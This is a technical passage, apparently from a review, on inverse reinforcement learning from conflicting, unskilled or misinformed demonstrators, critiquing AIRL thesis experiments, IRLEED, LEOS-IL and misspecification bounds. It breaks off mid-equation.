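Ke and colleagues tested the difference with an expert who chooses equally between two actions and never takes a third. The learner had only three policies to pick from: always take the first action, always take the second, or mix all three. If we call the actions left, right and middle, and let the mixed policy crash on 20% of passes, the divergences are:

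| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 40% left, 40% right, 20% middle | 0.22 | 0.07 | infinite |

Reverse KL favours the policy that never crashes. The other two favour the mixture, and Jensen–Shannon does so until the mixture crashes on half its passes. Ke and colleagues calculated the best policy exactly in this problem and in a 3 by 3 grid with an undesirable square in the centre. In both problems, the best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's behaviours, while the best policy under the other divergences was a compromise between them.

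This result depends on limiting which policies the learner can choose. If the learner could also go left half the time and right half the time, that policy would have zero divergence on all three measures. So if a policy can represent the mixture, reverse KL alone doesn't explain why a learner would drop a demonstrator. A network that chooses among a few discrete actions can usually represent it, but a robot arm policy with a fixed amount of noise around one movement can't.

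There is little evidence from larger problems. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a forward-KL version of AIRL and compared it with the original on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations of the Ant robot, AIRL scored 6,024, the forward-KL version scored 6,607, and direct copying of actions scored 82. The direction of the divergence made little difference, and they attribute most of the advantage over copying to matching the states the expert visits. They say their results neither support nor reject the idea that mode-seeking helps, and that testing it would require experts with several behaviours. Ke and colleagues also used experts with a single behaviour in their robot tests, and had to mix in some of the true reward to make training reliable.

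Training can also stall before the policy reaches the ideal mixture. The reward for a neglected route can draw the policy back only when the policy tries that route. If it goes left on 1% of passes, a batch of 50 passes has a 60% chance of containing no left pass, and so no direct evidence that going left is rewarded. In a longer task, where the other route takes many unusual steps in a row, the policy may never try all of it.

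This kind of collapse is a familiar problem with GANs. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, a 2022 paper on robot movement, the collapsed policy repeats only a high-reward part of the motion it should copy. The paper uses a different loss and gives the discriminator several consecutive steps as input, so that repeating one safe fragment is no longer a good way to get reward. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes a different failure, in which the discriminator becomes so accurate that all the policy's steps get the same reward, leaving it nothing to learn from. Adding noise to the discriminator helped most.

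The literature uses "mode collapse" for two opposite outcomes. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) says that GAIL captures only a subset of the demonstrated behaviours. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that GAIL's policy averages over strategies and matches none of the experts. For A and B, the first outcome is a robot that always passes on one side, and the second could be a robot that hits the obstacle.

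### Koev's landing experiments

Koev's bachelor's thesis tests AIRL directly on demonstrations made under different rewards. Koev trained one AIRL policy on each mixture, plus a control without conflicting demonstrations, and averaged each policy's score over 100 episodes. The scores use the environment's standard reward, without the terms that made the demonstrators differ. In Lunar Lander, where one demonstrator approached the pad from the left and the other from the right, the results were:

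| Demonstrations (left : right) | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 263.9 | 57.3 |
| 50 : 50 | 274.3 | 52.2 |
| 40 : 60 | 179.8 | 112.6 |
| 25 : 75 | 214.5 | 94.9 |
| 10 : 90 | 225.4 | 88.2 |

Each policy was tested over 100 episodes, so the 84-point gap between the control and the 40:60 policy is far too large to be luck in the test episodes. It could still be luck in training, because there was only one training run per mixture. Conflict is a poor explanation for why the even split did best and the nearly even split did worst. Koev suggests that the random seed may have caused the 40:60 result. AIRL scores can vary a good deal between seeds. On the Hopper robot, for example, Ghasemipour and colleagues report a standard deviation of up to 14% of the mean over three seeds.

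Koev also suggests that scores are low at 25:75 and 10:90 because landing on the right of the pad takes longer than going straight down, and the standard reward favours quick landings. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a policy only on the right-hand demonstrator. Without that policy, nobody can tell how much of a low score comes from the conflict and how much from the style of the demonstrator who supplied most of the data.

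The scores are also little help in judging how AIRL handled the conflict, because the standard reward measures whether the learner picked up the goal both demonstrators shared, which was to land. The side the learner approached from would show how it handled their disagreement, but the thesis doesn't report this. Similarly, a robot trained on A and B that always passes on the left would get a perfect score on a test that only counted crashes.

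In the second environment, Koev did count something the demonstrators disagreed about, which was whether to rely more on the main engine or the side engines.

| Demonstrations (main : side) | Mean score | Standard deviation | Main engine uses | Side engine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 177.4 | 89.8 | 70 | 21 |
| 90 : 10 | 192.0 | 25.7 | 100 | 14 |
| 75 : 25 | 180.3 | 74.8 | 75 | 48 |
| 50 : 50 | 168.7 | 112.1 | 86 | 54 |
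| 25 : 75 | 186.7 | 63.0 | 70 | 38 |

Koev concludes that AIRL tries to average the two reward functions. The two ends of the table fit this, since the 90:10 policy uses the main engine more and the side engines less than the 25:75 policy does, but the trend between them doesn't. If the learner matched the pooled average, main engine use would fall steadily as the share of side-engine demonstrations grew, and side engine use would rise steadily. Instead, main engine use falls to 75 and then rises to 86, while side engine use peaks at 54 and drops to 38 when side-engine demonstrations are most common. These results don't confirm averaging, but they don't refute it either, because there was only one run per mixture and the counts have no measure of spread.

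Every mixed policy also fired its engines more often in total than the control did (108 to 140 times, against 91), although each demonstrator had learned to use one of the engines sparingly. This may be because a policy that mixes two landing styles step by step has to correct for switching between them. That is a guess, and checking it would require the demonstrators' own engine counts.

Koev also observes that scores rose and varied less as main-engine demonstrations became more common, perhaps because a spacecraft needs the main engine to slow down. This pattern holds from 50:50 to 90:10, but the 25:75 policy scored higher than both the 50:50 and 75:25 policies.

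### Gold or gem

The third environment is the grid where one demonstrator wanted only the gold and the other only the gem. The standard reward gives 1 point for each item brought home and subtracts 1 point if a dragon kills the agent.

| Demonstrations (gem : gold) | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 : 50 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 40 : 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 : 75 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
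| 10 : 90 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A policy that collected both items and died on about 7% of trips would get the control's score. None of the mixed policies collected both. This surprised Koev, who had expected AIRL to average the behaviours, as it seemed to in the other environments. He concludes that AIRL learned only one of the two objectives.

But the scores alone can't show this, because each demonstrator had learned to collect only one item. A policy that copied the mixture perfectly, fetching the gold on half its trips and the gem on the rest, would also score 1.0 every time. The gap between 1.0 and 1.8 shows that the learner didn't combine the two goals, something no demonstrator had done.

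The scoring procedure could also hide a mixture. Koev used a standard library function that by default always takes the policy's most probable action. A policy that headed for the gold with 51% probability would then fetch it every time in the test, just as a robot that maximises a reward fitted to the pooled data follows the majority.

Koev's better evidence is a plot of the learned reward. He summed the rewards that the 50:50 network predicted over 100 trajectories, and the total was positive for the gold and negative for the gem. In his view, the discriminator treats trips to the gold as consistent with the demonstrations and trips to the gem as inconsistent. This is not ideal, because half of the demonstrations went to the gem.

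An accurate discriminator would also not learn this if the policy only ever went for the gold. Every trip to the gem would then come from a demonstration, so steps towards the gem would get a very high reward. A negative reward for the gem makes more sense if the policy had recently been going there more often than the demonstrations do. With equal numbers of demonstrations for each item and a policy that went for the gem 90% of the time, the formula above gives log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the gem and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the gold, which matches the signs in the plot. The policy and discriminator may therefore have been swinging between the two items when training stopped, but this is an inference from the formula. Plots from several points in training, and from several runs, would show whether the preference was swinging or settled.

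The plot covers only one of the four mixtures, but it is the only direct look at a learned reward in the thesis. The other results measure the policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward. Koev never trained a new agent on the recovered reward, which is how Labbé tested maximum entropy IRL and how Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward works in a new environment.

Koev's poster concludes that IRL "can learn optimal policies even with conflicting demonstrations". This is reasonable for Lunar Lander, if it means that the learner can land, because the policies learned from mixed demonstrations land about as well as the control. In the grid, the policies are optimal only for someone who wants a single item. They score barely more than half as much as the control under the reward Koev used to judge them, and one of the two demonstrators may get nothing they wanted.

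### How many malicious demonstrations it takes

Koev also trained AIRL on mixtures in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the demonstrations were malicious. In all three environments, the policy trained with 10% did about as well as the control, and those trained with 25% and 50% failed to learn. Each condition again had only one training run, but a consistent pattern across nine runs is harder to attribute to bad seeds than a single odd score. This is the thesis's most convincing result, although Koev reports it only as learning curves, without final scores.

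In each of Koev's three environments, malicious demonstrations did no visible damage at 10% of the data, and failure began somewhere between 10% and 25%. His statement that even a small portion had a great impact is therefore true only if a quarter counts as small. He also expects that harder environments would need fewer malicious demonstrations to disrupt learning, but the results don't show this, since failure began in the same range in all three.

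A simple averaging model doesn't predict failure at 25%. If a share m of the demonstrators has the reward −R and the rest have R, the average reward is

(1 − m)R − mR = (1 − 2m)R

When 25% of demonstrators are malicious, the average reward is half of R, which has the same optimal policies as R. The average reaches zero only at 50%. Averaging choices instead of rewards gives the same threshold for a single choice between two actions, because the better action stays more common until half the demonstrators are malicious.

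One explanation is that AIRL learns from individual steps rather than whole demonstrations. In the grid, the malicious agent stands in a dragon's square until it dies, which takes ten steps on average at a 10% chance of death per step. If a malicious demonstration has three times as many steps as a good one, then 25% of the demonstrations supply half of the steps, while 10% supply only a quarter. The failure would then start close to where Koev found it. This is an inference, and it holds only if he mixed the data by demonstration and the malicious demonstrations were much longer.

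Another possible cause is that good and malicious demonstrators soon end up in different states. A spacecraft that is already tumbling appears mostly in the malicious demonstrations, so the pooled policy for those states is mostly malicious, whatever the overall share of malicious demonstrations. A learner that tips over by accident could then learn to make the tumbling worse instead of recovering. But this would do some harm at 10% too, so it doesn't explain why the damage there was too small to see. Unstable training could also contribute. Repeating the runs at 15% and 20%, and counting malicious steps as well as demonstrations, would help separate these explanations.

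### Related studies since

Later studies change the algorithm or the kind of conflict, so none is a direct replication. Alipanah and Pant's conference poster, *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (2025), reports that making 10% of 1,000 demonstrations malicious lowered the average return by about 10 units. This doesn't necessarily contradict Koev. A 10-point drop on Lunar Lander's scale would be too small to notice with one run per condition, and Koev's 50:50 policy beat the control by that much. The poster also reports that an adversary whose features closely resembled the expert's did less damage, even when it supplied a large share of the data. The averaging model predicts this because a demonstration affects the fitted reward only through its features.

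Koev returned to mixed demonstrations in a master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (2026), which works with driving demonstrations that differ in social intent. This later thesis uses IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly and has no separate discriminator to train, so it can't show whether AIRL's results in the first thesis would hold up over more runs. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trains a policy with a reward derived from a learned classifier. It allows demonstrators to differ in unknown ways, but only in expertise, because its goal is to match a single optimal policy.

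A larger study would also need to check its code. In another Delft bachelor's thesis, *What are the implications of Curriculum Learning strategy on IRL methods?*, Vlasenko (2023) found an error in an existing AIRL implementation. The program paired the last state of each episode with the first state of the next, so the discriminator classified a step that had never happened. The error slowed learning even though the demonstrations didn't conflict. Koev used a different code library, and there is no sign that it had the same fault. But his grid gives a reward only when the agent gets home, at the end of an episode, where an error like this would do the most harm. Training AIRL on each demonstrator separately before mixing them would catch such a problem and also supply the single-demonstrator scores that his comparison lacks.

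## When demonstrators share a goal but differ in skill or beliefs

Suppose a beginner wants exactly what A wants, which is to pass the obstacle on the left, but steers badly and goes left on only 60 of 100 passes. If he is Boltzmann-rational, his choices depend on the product of his rationality parameter β and the gap g between his rewards for left and right:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg))

The beginner's 60/40 split gives βg = log(60/40), or about 0.405, where β is his reliability and g is the reward gap between the two sides. He could be fairly reliable and care a little (β = 1, g = 0.405), or be unreliable and care ten times as much (β = 0.1, g = 4.05). More passes would give a more precise estimate of βg but would never separate β from g. The same problem occurs in longer tasks, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the optimal action values by ten, and dividing β by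 ten cancels the change. A learner that assumes everyone is equally skilled will therefore infer that the beginner, like C, hardly minds which side he takes.

This mistake is less serious than it sounds. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count an error as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

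| What the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are still the likeliest and every action sometimes occurs | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The second row also covers pooled demonstrators who differ only in β. Each of them takes the best action most often in every state, so the mixture does too. For example, an expert with A's reward and β = 2 goes left 98.2% of the time, and a beginner with the same reward and β = 0.2 goes left 60% of the time. An equal mix of the two goes left 79% of the time, and the fitted reward is still higher for going left. With enough data and a reward function flexible enough to reproduce the pooled behaviour, a Boltzmann-rational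 learner finds the right optimal policy even if the demonstrations aren't labelled by skill.

Differences in β also scale the log-odds of every choice by the same factor, which differences in goals usually don't. If the log-odds of the expert's choices are 4 at the obstacle and 1 at a doorway, a demonstrator with a tenth of her β should have log-odds of 0.4 and 0.1, and the two should never favour opposite actions. This could be a useful check when the recordings include demonstrators' names, but it needs a lot of data. Log-odds of 0.1 mean choosing one side 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 passes through the doorway to distinguish that from a coin toss by two standard errors.

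### Mistakes that look like goals

Skill rarely varies so conveniently. A person who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake repeatedly, so the wrong action can be her most likely one. In the extreme case, a demonstrator shares A's goal but always picks the worst route available, and drives into the obstacle every time. Koev's malicious agents, which maximise −R, behave the same way. Because maximising −R is the same calculation as minimising R, no recording of behaviour can distinguish a demonstrator who skilfully pursues the opposite goal from one who shares the goal but always chooses the worst action. In the Boltzmann formula, a β of −2 with reward R gives the same probabilities as a β of 2 with reward −R.

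False beliefs can produce less extreme versions of the same problem. Suppose a cyclist who cares only about reaching the office believes that roadworks have made the street take three steps instead of one. She expects a return of 6.56 from the street and 7.29 from the canal, so she takes the canal. An observer who knows that the street is clear, and assumes she knows it too, has to conclude that she dislikes the street by at least 0.9. A navigation system trained on her trips would then avoid a street she would gladly use.

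People can also contradict themselves without changing their values. Suppose the cyclist discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting. Stopping at a café gives her a reward of 3 immediately, and arriving at work on time gives her 5 two steps later. Four steps before the café, the stop is worth 3/5 = 0.6 and arriving on time is worth 5/7 = 0.71, so she plans to ride past. At the door, the stop is worth 3 and arriving on time only 5/3 = 1.67, so she goes in. If the learner assumes exponential discounting by a factor of γ per step, her plan requires γ² to be above 0.6 and her behaviour at the door requires it to be below 0.6. No γ explains both choices, so the learner may mistake her for two people with different goals.

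Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) addresses both kinds of error. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of reducing misspecification by adding detail to the model of behaviour by hand. In the examples above, this would mean adding to the learner's model the possibility that the cyclist has the wrong map or discounts hyperbolically. The learner then needs evidence to distinguish an error from an unusual preference, because either can explain the same trip.

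### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result against learning people's goals and errors together, however much of their behaviour is observed, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), summarise the result as showing that a reward function and a behavioural model can't both be learned from a single dataset, even with a preference for explanations that are jointly simple.

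A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, whether that rule is rational, biased or absurd. An observer sees a policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π satisfies this equation for every R.

The natural reply is that a planner like this is cheating, and that we should prefer the simplest pair. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair. Anyone who has p and R can compute π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. Several useless pairs come within a few bits of this minimum. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, they include:

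- a planner that ignores rewards and returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises reward, with the previous reward negated

One pair of goals and biases describes a person who wants nothing, another describes a person who never makes mistakes, and a third describes a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. The correct pair would contain the person's real goals and real biases, but it may be longer than these. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour a useless explanation over the correct one.

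A preference for simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward. For any planner p and reward R, a second planner that negates its input and then applies p produces the same behaviour when given −R. The negation makes the planner's description only a few bits longer.

Observing more people doesn't help if each of them may have a different planner. For any reward, there is one planner that makes A go left and another that makes B go right. We can therefore always describe A and B as competent people who want different things, or as people who want the same thing when at least one of them is bad at getting it. Deciding between these descriptions requires an assumption about people or evidence from outside the recordings.

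The theorem does not apply to a learner that starts with such an assumption. Nearly all IRL algorithms require β to be positive, which rules out a person who always acts against her own goals. This is reasonable for most people most of the time, but it does not determine how much of an ordinary person's behaviour is error.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. It also reports Chan and colleagues' (2021) finding that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one if the learner knows the type of irrationality. For example, if the learner knows that the β of the beginner at the obstacle is 1, it can infer a reward gap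 of 0.405 from his 60/40 split, whereas it can infer only that the gap isn't negative from an optimal demonstrator who always goes left.

### Estimating bias and precision

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator two kinds of error. Their method, IRLEED, supposes that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version of a shared reward, and does so with limited precision:

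rᵢ = (θ + εᵢ) · f, with πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp( βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) )

Here f is the list of features, θ holds the shared weights, εᵢ is demonstrator i's bias, βᵢ is demonstrator i's precision, and Qᵢ is the soft action value under rᵢ. Setting every εᵢ to zero and every βᵢ to 1 gives ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

The method fits all the parameters by maximum likelihood. If f̃ᵢ is the average feature count in demonstrator i's recordings and f̄ᵢ is the average that the current model predicts for that demonstrator, the gradients are

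for θ: Σ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)
for εᵢ: βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)
for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

The bias εᵢ therefore moves to match demonstrator i's behaviour, while θ moves to match everyone's, with more weight on demonstrators whose precision βᵢ is higher. The precision βᵢ rises when demonstrator i's behaviour earns more reward than the model's, measured by the reward estimated for that demonstrator, and falls when it earns less.

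In these equations, adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the likelihood can't determine which part of a reward is shared and which part is bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the fit can even produce a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each person. Their practical version therefore uses neural networks and penalises large biases, which builds in the assumption that each demonstrator's reward differs only slightly from the common one.

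The first test of IRLEED used a grid with five simulated demonstrators, who each provided 40 trajectories. Over 121 combinations of bias and precision, with 100 random seeds for each, IRLEED improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased. This test suits the method because the simulated biases were independent and centred on zero, so the average of five is typically only 45% as large as a single one. If all five demonstrators had shared the same bias, it would not have averaged out, and IRLEED could not have distinguished it from the shared reward.

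The next test used CartPole and Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators for each dataset and 30 seeds. It compared IRLEED with two other methods. IQ-Learn, the algorithm this version of IRLEED builds on, treats the demonstrators as one group. ILEED, an earlier method, estimates expertise but copies actions and doesn't account for biased rewards. The scores below are for learning from recordings alone, and a score of 1 matches the best demonstrator.

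| Task | Demonstrators' errors | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Noise and bias | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| CartPole | Bias only | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander | Noise and bias | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander | Bias only | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases, although in one of them it only tied with ILEED. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Beliaev and Pedarsani mixed recordings from policies that scored 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on the mixture, but worse than learning from the best policy alone.

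IRLEED's test with human players is harder to interpret. It combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of people playing the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. But the people were better players than the program, averaging 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert. Their data were harder to use because the recordings were browser screenshots with different colours and timing. IRLEED handled this mismatch, but its "expertise" parameters probably didn't mainly reflect skill in this test.

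In all the simulated tests except Hopper, the biased demonstrators literally acted on different rewards or action values. They count as biased because the researchers scored the results under the undistorted version. If A and B both know what they want, the same equations apply but the label is wrong. Suppose they supply plenty of data, their precisions are fixed at 1 and the penalty is weak. The fit then recovers each person's reward almost exactly, and the penalty sets the shared reward to the average of the two:

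| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 1 | −10 | −1 |
| B's reward | −1 | −10 | 1 |
| Shared reward | 0 | −10 | 0 |

This is C's reward. A robot that maximised it would avoid crashes, but the model treats A's and B's preferences as equal and opposite errors. With three people like A and one like B, the shared reward would be 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, and the robot would always go left. The fitted model still contains each person's reward as θ + εᵢ, so a researcher who suspects a real disagreement can examine the individual rewards before discarding them.

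### One good policy and one bad one

*Imitating the Imperfect* uses a simpler description of expertise. Its method, LEOS-IL, supposes that there is one optimal occupancy measure ρ* and one suboptimal one, ρ_sub, and that each demonstrator's data is a blend of the two:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ*(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_sub(s, a)

The expertise level αᵢ is the share of steps that come from the optimal policy. The method requires each recording to be labeled with its demonstrator, but it doesn't require step labels or known expertise levels.

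The names are useful because good steps are commoner in a good demonstrator's data. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. If a step belongs only to the optimal policy, there is a 90% chance that the first person made it. If it belongs only to the suboptimal policy, the chance is 10%. A classifier that learns to guess who made each step therefore also learns which steps are good. In general, if x is the probability that a step is optimal, the probability that it came from demonstrator i is proportional to

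μᵢ [ (αᵢ − α′) x + α′ (1 − αᵢ) ]

where μᵢ is that person's share of the data and α′ is the expertise level expected where the classifier will be used, which the researchers set to 0.5.

The expertise levels are unknown, so the algorithm starts with random values and trains the classifier. It then re-estimates each αᵢ as the share of demonstrator i's steps that the classifier scores above 0.5, and repeats the process. If the estimates are almost identical, it starts again with new random values. The algorithm then trains a policy using the classifier's output as the reward, and keeps correcting the classifier as the policy gathers experience.

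The first stage can finish with the good and bad labels reversed. Swapping ρ* with ρ_sub and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ describes exactly the same data, so we can't tell from the recordings which labeling is correct. This is a practical case of the sign problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The researchers solve it by asking an expert to check the labels of five steps and flipping every label if most are wrong. Asking a single question worked about as well. This little outside evidence is enough because the model leaves only two possibilities.

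The tests used simulated robots and six demonstrators with 5,000 steps each. The good steps came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from an early version of it. In one test the expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15. The table compares the average scores of LEOS-IL with those of GAIL, which treats every recording as expert behaviour, and of GAIL trained only on the good steps.

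| Robot | Expertise levels | GAIL, all steps | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |

Even when 90% of the steps were bad, the method came close to what GAIL achieved with a perfect filter. Its estimates of αᵢ were off by less than 0.004 on average with the wide range of expertise, but were too high with the narrow range. The Ant demonstrators' true levels ran from 0.05 to 0.15, while the estimates ran from 0.15 to 0.25. Only 52% of the Ant steps that the first stage labelled good were actually good, but the second stage raised this to 98%.

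These are strong results, but two features of the tests made the problem easier. The researchers built the data by mixing steps from exactly two policies, as the model assumes, whereas real beginners go wrong in many ways. They also gave the algorithm the true share of good steps. When they set this share to 20% instead of the correct 10%, the Ant score fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low did little harm, so it would be safer to guess low.

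None of the tests includes demonstrators with different goals, but the result for A and B follows from the model. If ρ* is the route on the left and ρ_sub is the route on the right, the model fits perfectly with an expertise level of 1 for A and 0 for B. These estimates are as far apart as they can be, so the check for identical values doesn't detect the problem. The expert's answers then determine the result, so the method classifies B as completely unskilled if the researchers ask A, and A as completely unskilled if they ask B. IRLEED would give the robot a compromise between A and B, while LEOS-IL would give it one person's reward and treat the other person's behaviour as incompetence.

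### How far wrong a fit can go

Any method that estimates expertise relies on a model of how people make mistakes, and every such model is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting error in the inferred reward with a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as scaling and potential shaping. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

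They prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward at almost any distance from the true one. This can happen when a demonstrator is nearly indifferent. With β = 1, a demonstrator who favours the left by 0.001 passes on the left 50.025% of the time, and one who favours the right by 0.001 does so 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the estimated proportions can reverse the inferred ranking. But choosing the wrong side leaves this demonstrator only 0.001 worse off, and the distance doesn't account for the size of a preference, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such error does serious harm.

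Their results on discounting are more worrying. If the learner assumes a different discount factor from the demonstrator's, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close the two factors are. At 0.5, the standardised rewards point 60 degrees apart. The same holds if either the learner or the demonstrator is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. If the learner assumes γ = 0.9, shaping with Φ = 5,000 on the street adds 4,500 when the cyclist enters and subtracts the same discounted amount when she leaves, so the data can't rule out the shaped reward. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the loss is worth only 4,450, which makes every trip along the street look 50 units better than it is. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can cause a large error. Skalse and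 Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Hong and colleagues start with a similar negative result but reach a more optimistic conclusion. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but still leads to an enormous error in the inferred reward. The construction changes the policy only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

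Their positive result assumes that the data identify a unique reward, and that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. If c measures the strength of that curvature, θ* is the true parameter vector and θ̃ is the inferred one, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence from the real policy to the assumed one)

Under these conditions, improving the model of the demonstrator lowers the ceiling on the error. They also bound the divergence when a demonstrator has the wrong discount factor:

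divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. The bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it comes to about 7.3, while a learner that assumed completely random actions would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

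The two groups disagree mainly about which rewards the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward and want a worst-case guarantee. They object that behaviour rarely identifies a unique reward and that Hong and colleagues leave the concavity condition largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. In their experiments, the learner also had to infer only one number, such as the value of a goal or the horizontal position of a landing pad. This setup excludes large shaping terms like the one above, so good results there are weak evidence about rewards represented by neural networks.

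Within that limit, the experiments are reassuring. In three small grids, a robot could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a more valuable goal, but 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were too short-sighted to go for the distant goal. In both cases, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same was true in Lunar Lander for demonstrators who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning.

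Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. The error in the inferred location shrank as the researchers moved the assumed policy closer to the human one. But they pooled all ten players' recordings to train a single human policy, so the experiment tests a correction for the group's typical mistakes, not for differences between players.

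## When demonstrators differ only slightly around a shared reward

Pooling is easiest to defend when people want nearly the same thing. Noothigattu and colleagues make this case precisely. They write the reward weights of demonstrator i as

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is a weight vector common to everyone and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each demonstrator and each feature. Every demonstrator acts optimally for her own weights. The learner sees one trajectory from each of them and tries to do well under w*, although probably nobody in the data has exactly those weights.

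### Copying the average demonstrator

Their benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one demonstrator at random at the start of each trajectory and behaves like her until the end. Its return under w* is therefore the average of the demonstrators' returns under w*.

A learner can match this return without knowing w*, because a policy with the same average features as the demonstrations has the same average return. If the average features differ by at most ε and w* has length at most 1, the returns also differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy IRL both match features, so this guarantee applies to both.

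Two sources of error remain, because the learner sees a limited number of people and each recording stops after L steps. With d features, each between −1 and 1, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a feature-matching policy comes within ε of the mixture's return with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) and L ≥ log( 3√d / ((1 − γ)ε) ) / log(1/γ)

where n is the number of demonstrators. With 5 features, γ = 0.9, a failure probability of 0.05 and an error of 1, this asks for about 133,000 demonstrators and 40 steps from each. Returns can reach √5/0.1, or about 22, in size, so an error of 1 is under 5% of the largest possible return.

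The bound is very loose. The proof uses a range for each return that is twice as wide as the possible range, and correcting this alone cuts the number to about 33,000. In the experiments, 50 demonstrators with 30 steps each were enough for Abbeel and Ng's method to achieve almost exactly the same return as the mixture.

### What the average demonstrator loses

Matching the mixture is useful only if the mixture is good. Suppose π* is the best policy under w*, and demonstrator i follows πᵢ. Her loss under w* is

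w* · μ(π*) − w* · μ(πᵢ) = [ wᵢ · μ(π*) − wᵢ · μ(πᵢ) ] + ηᵢ · ( μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*) )

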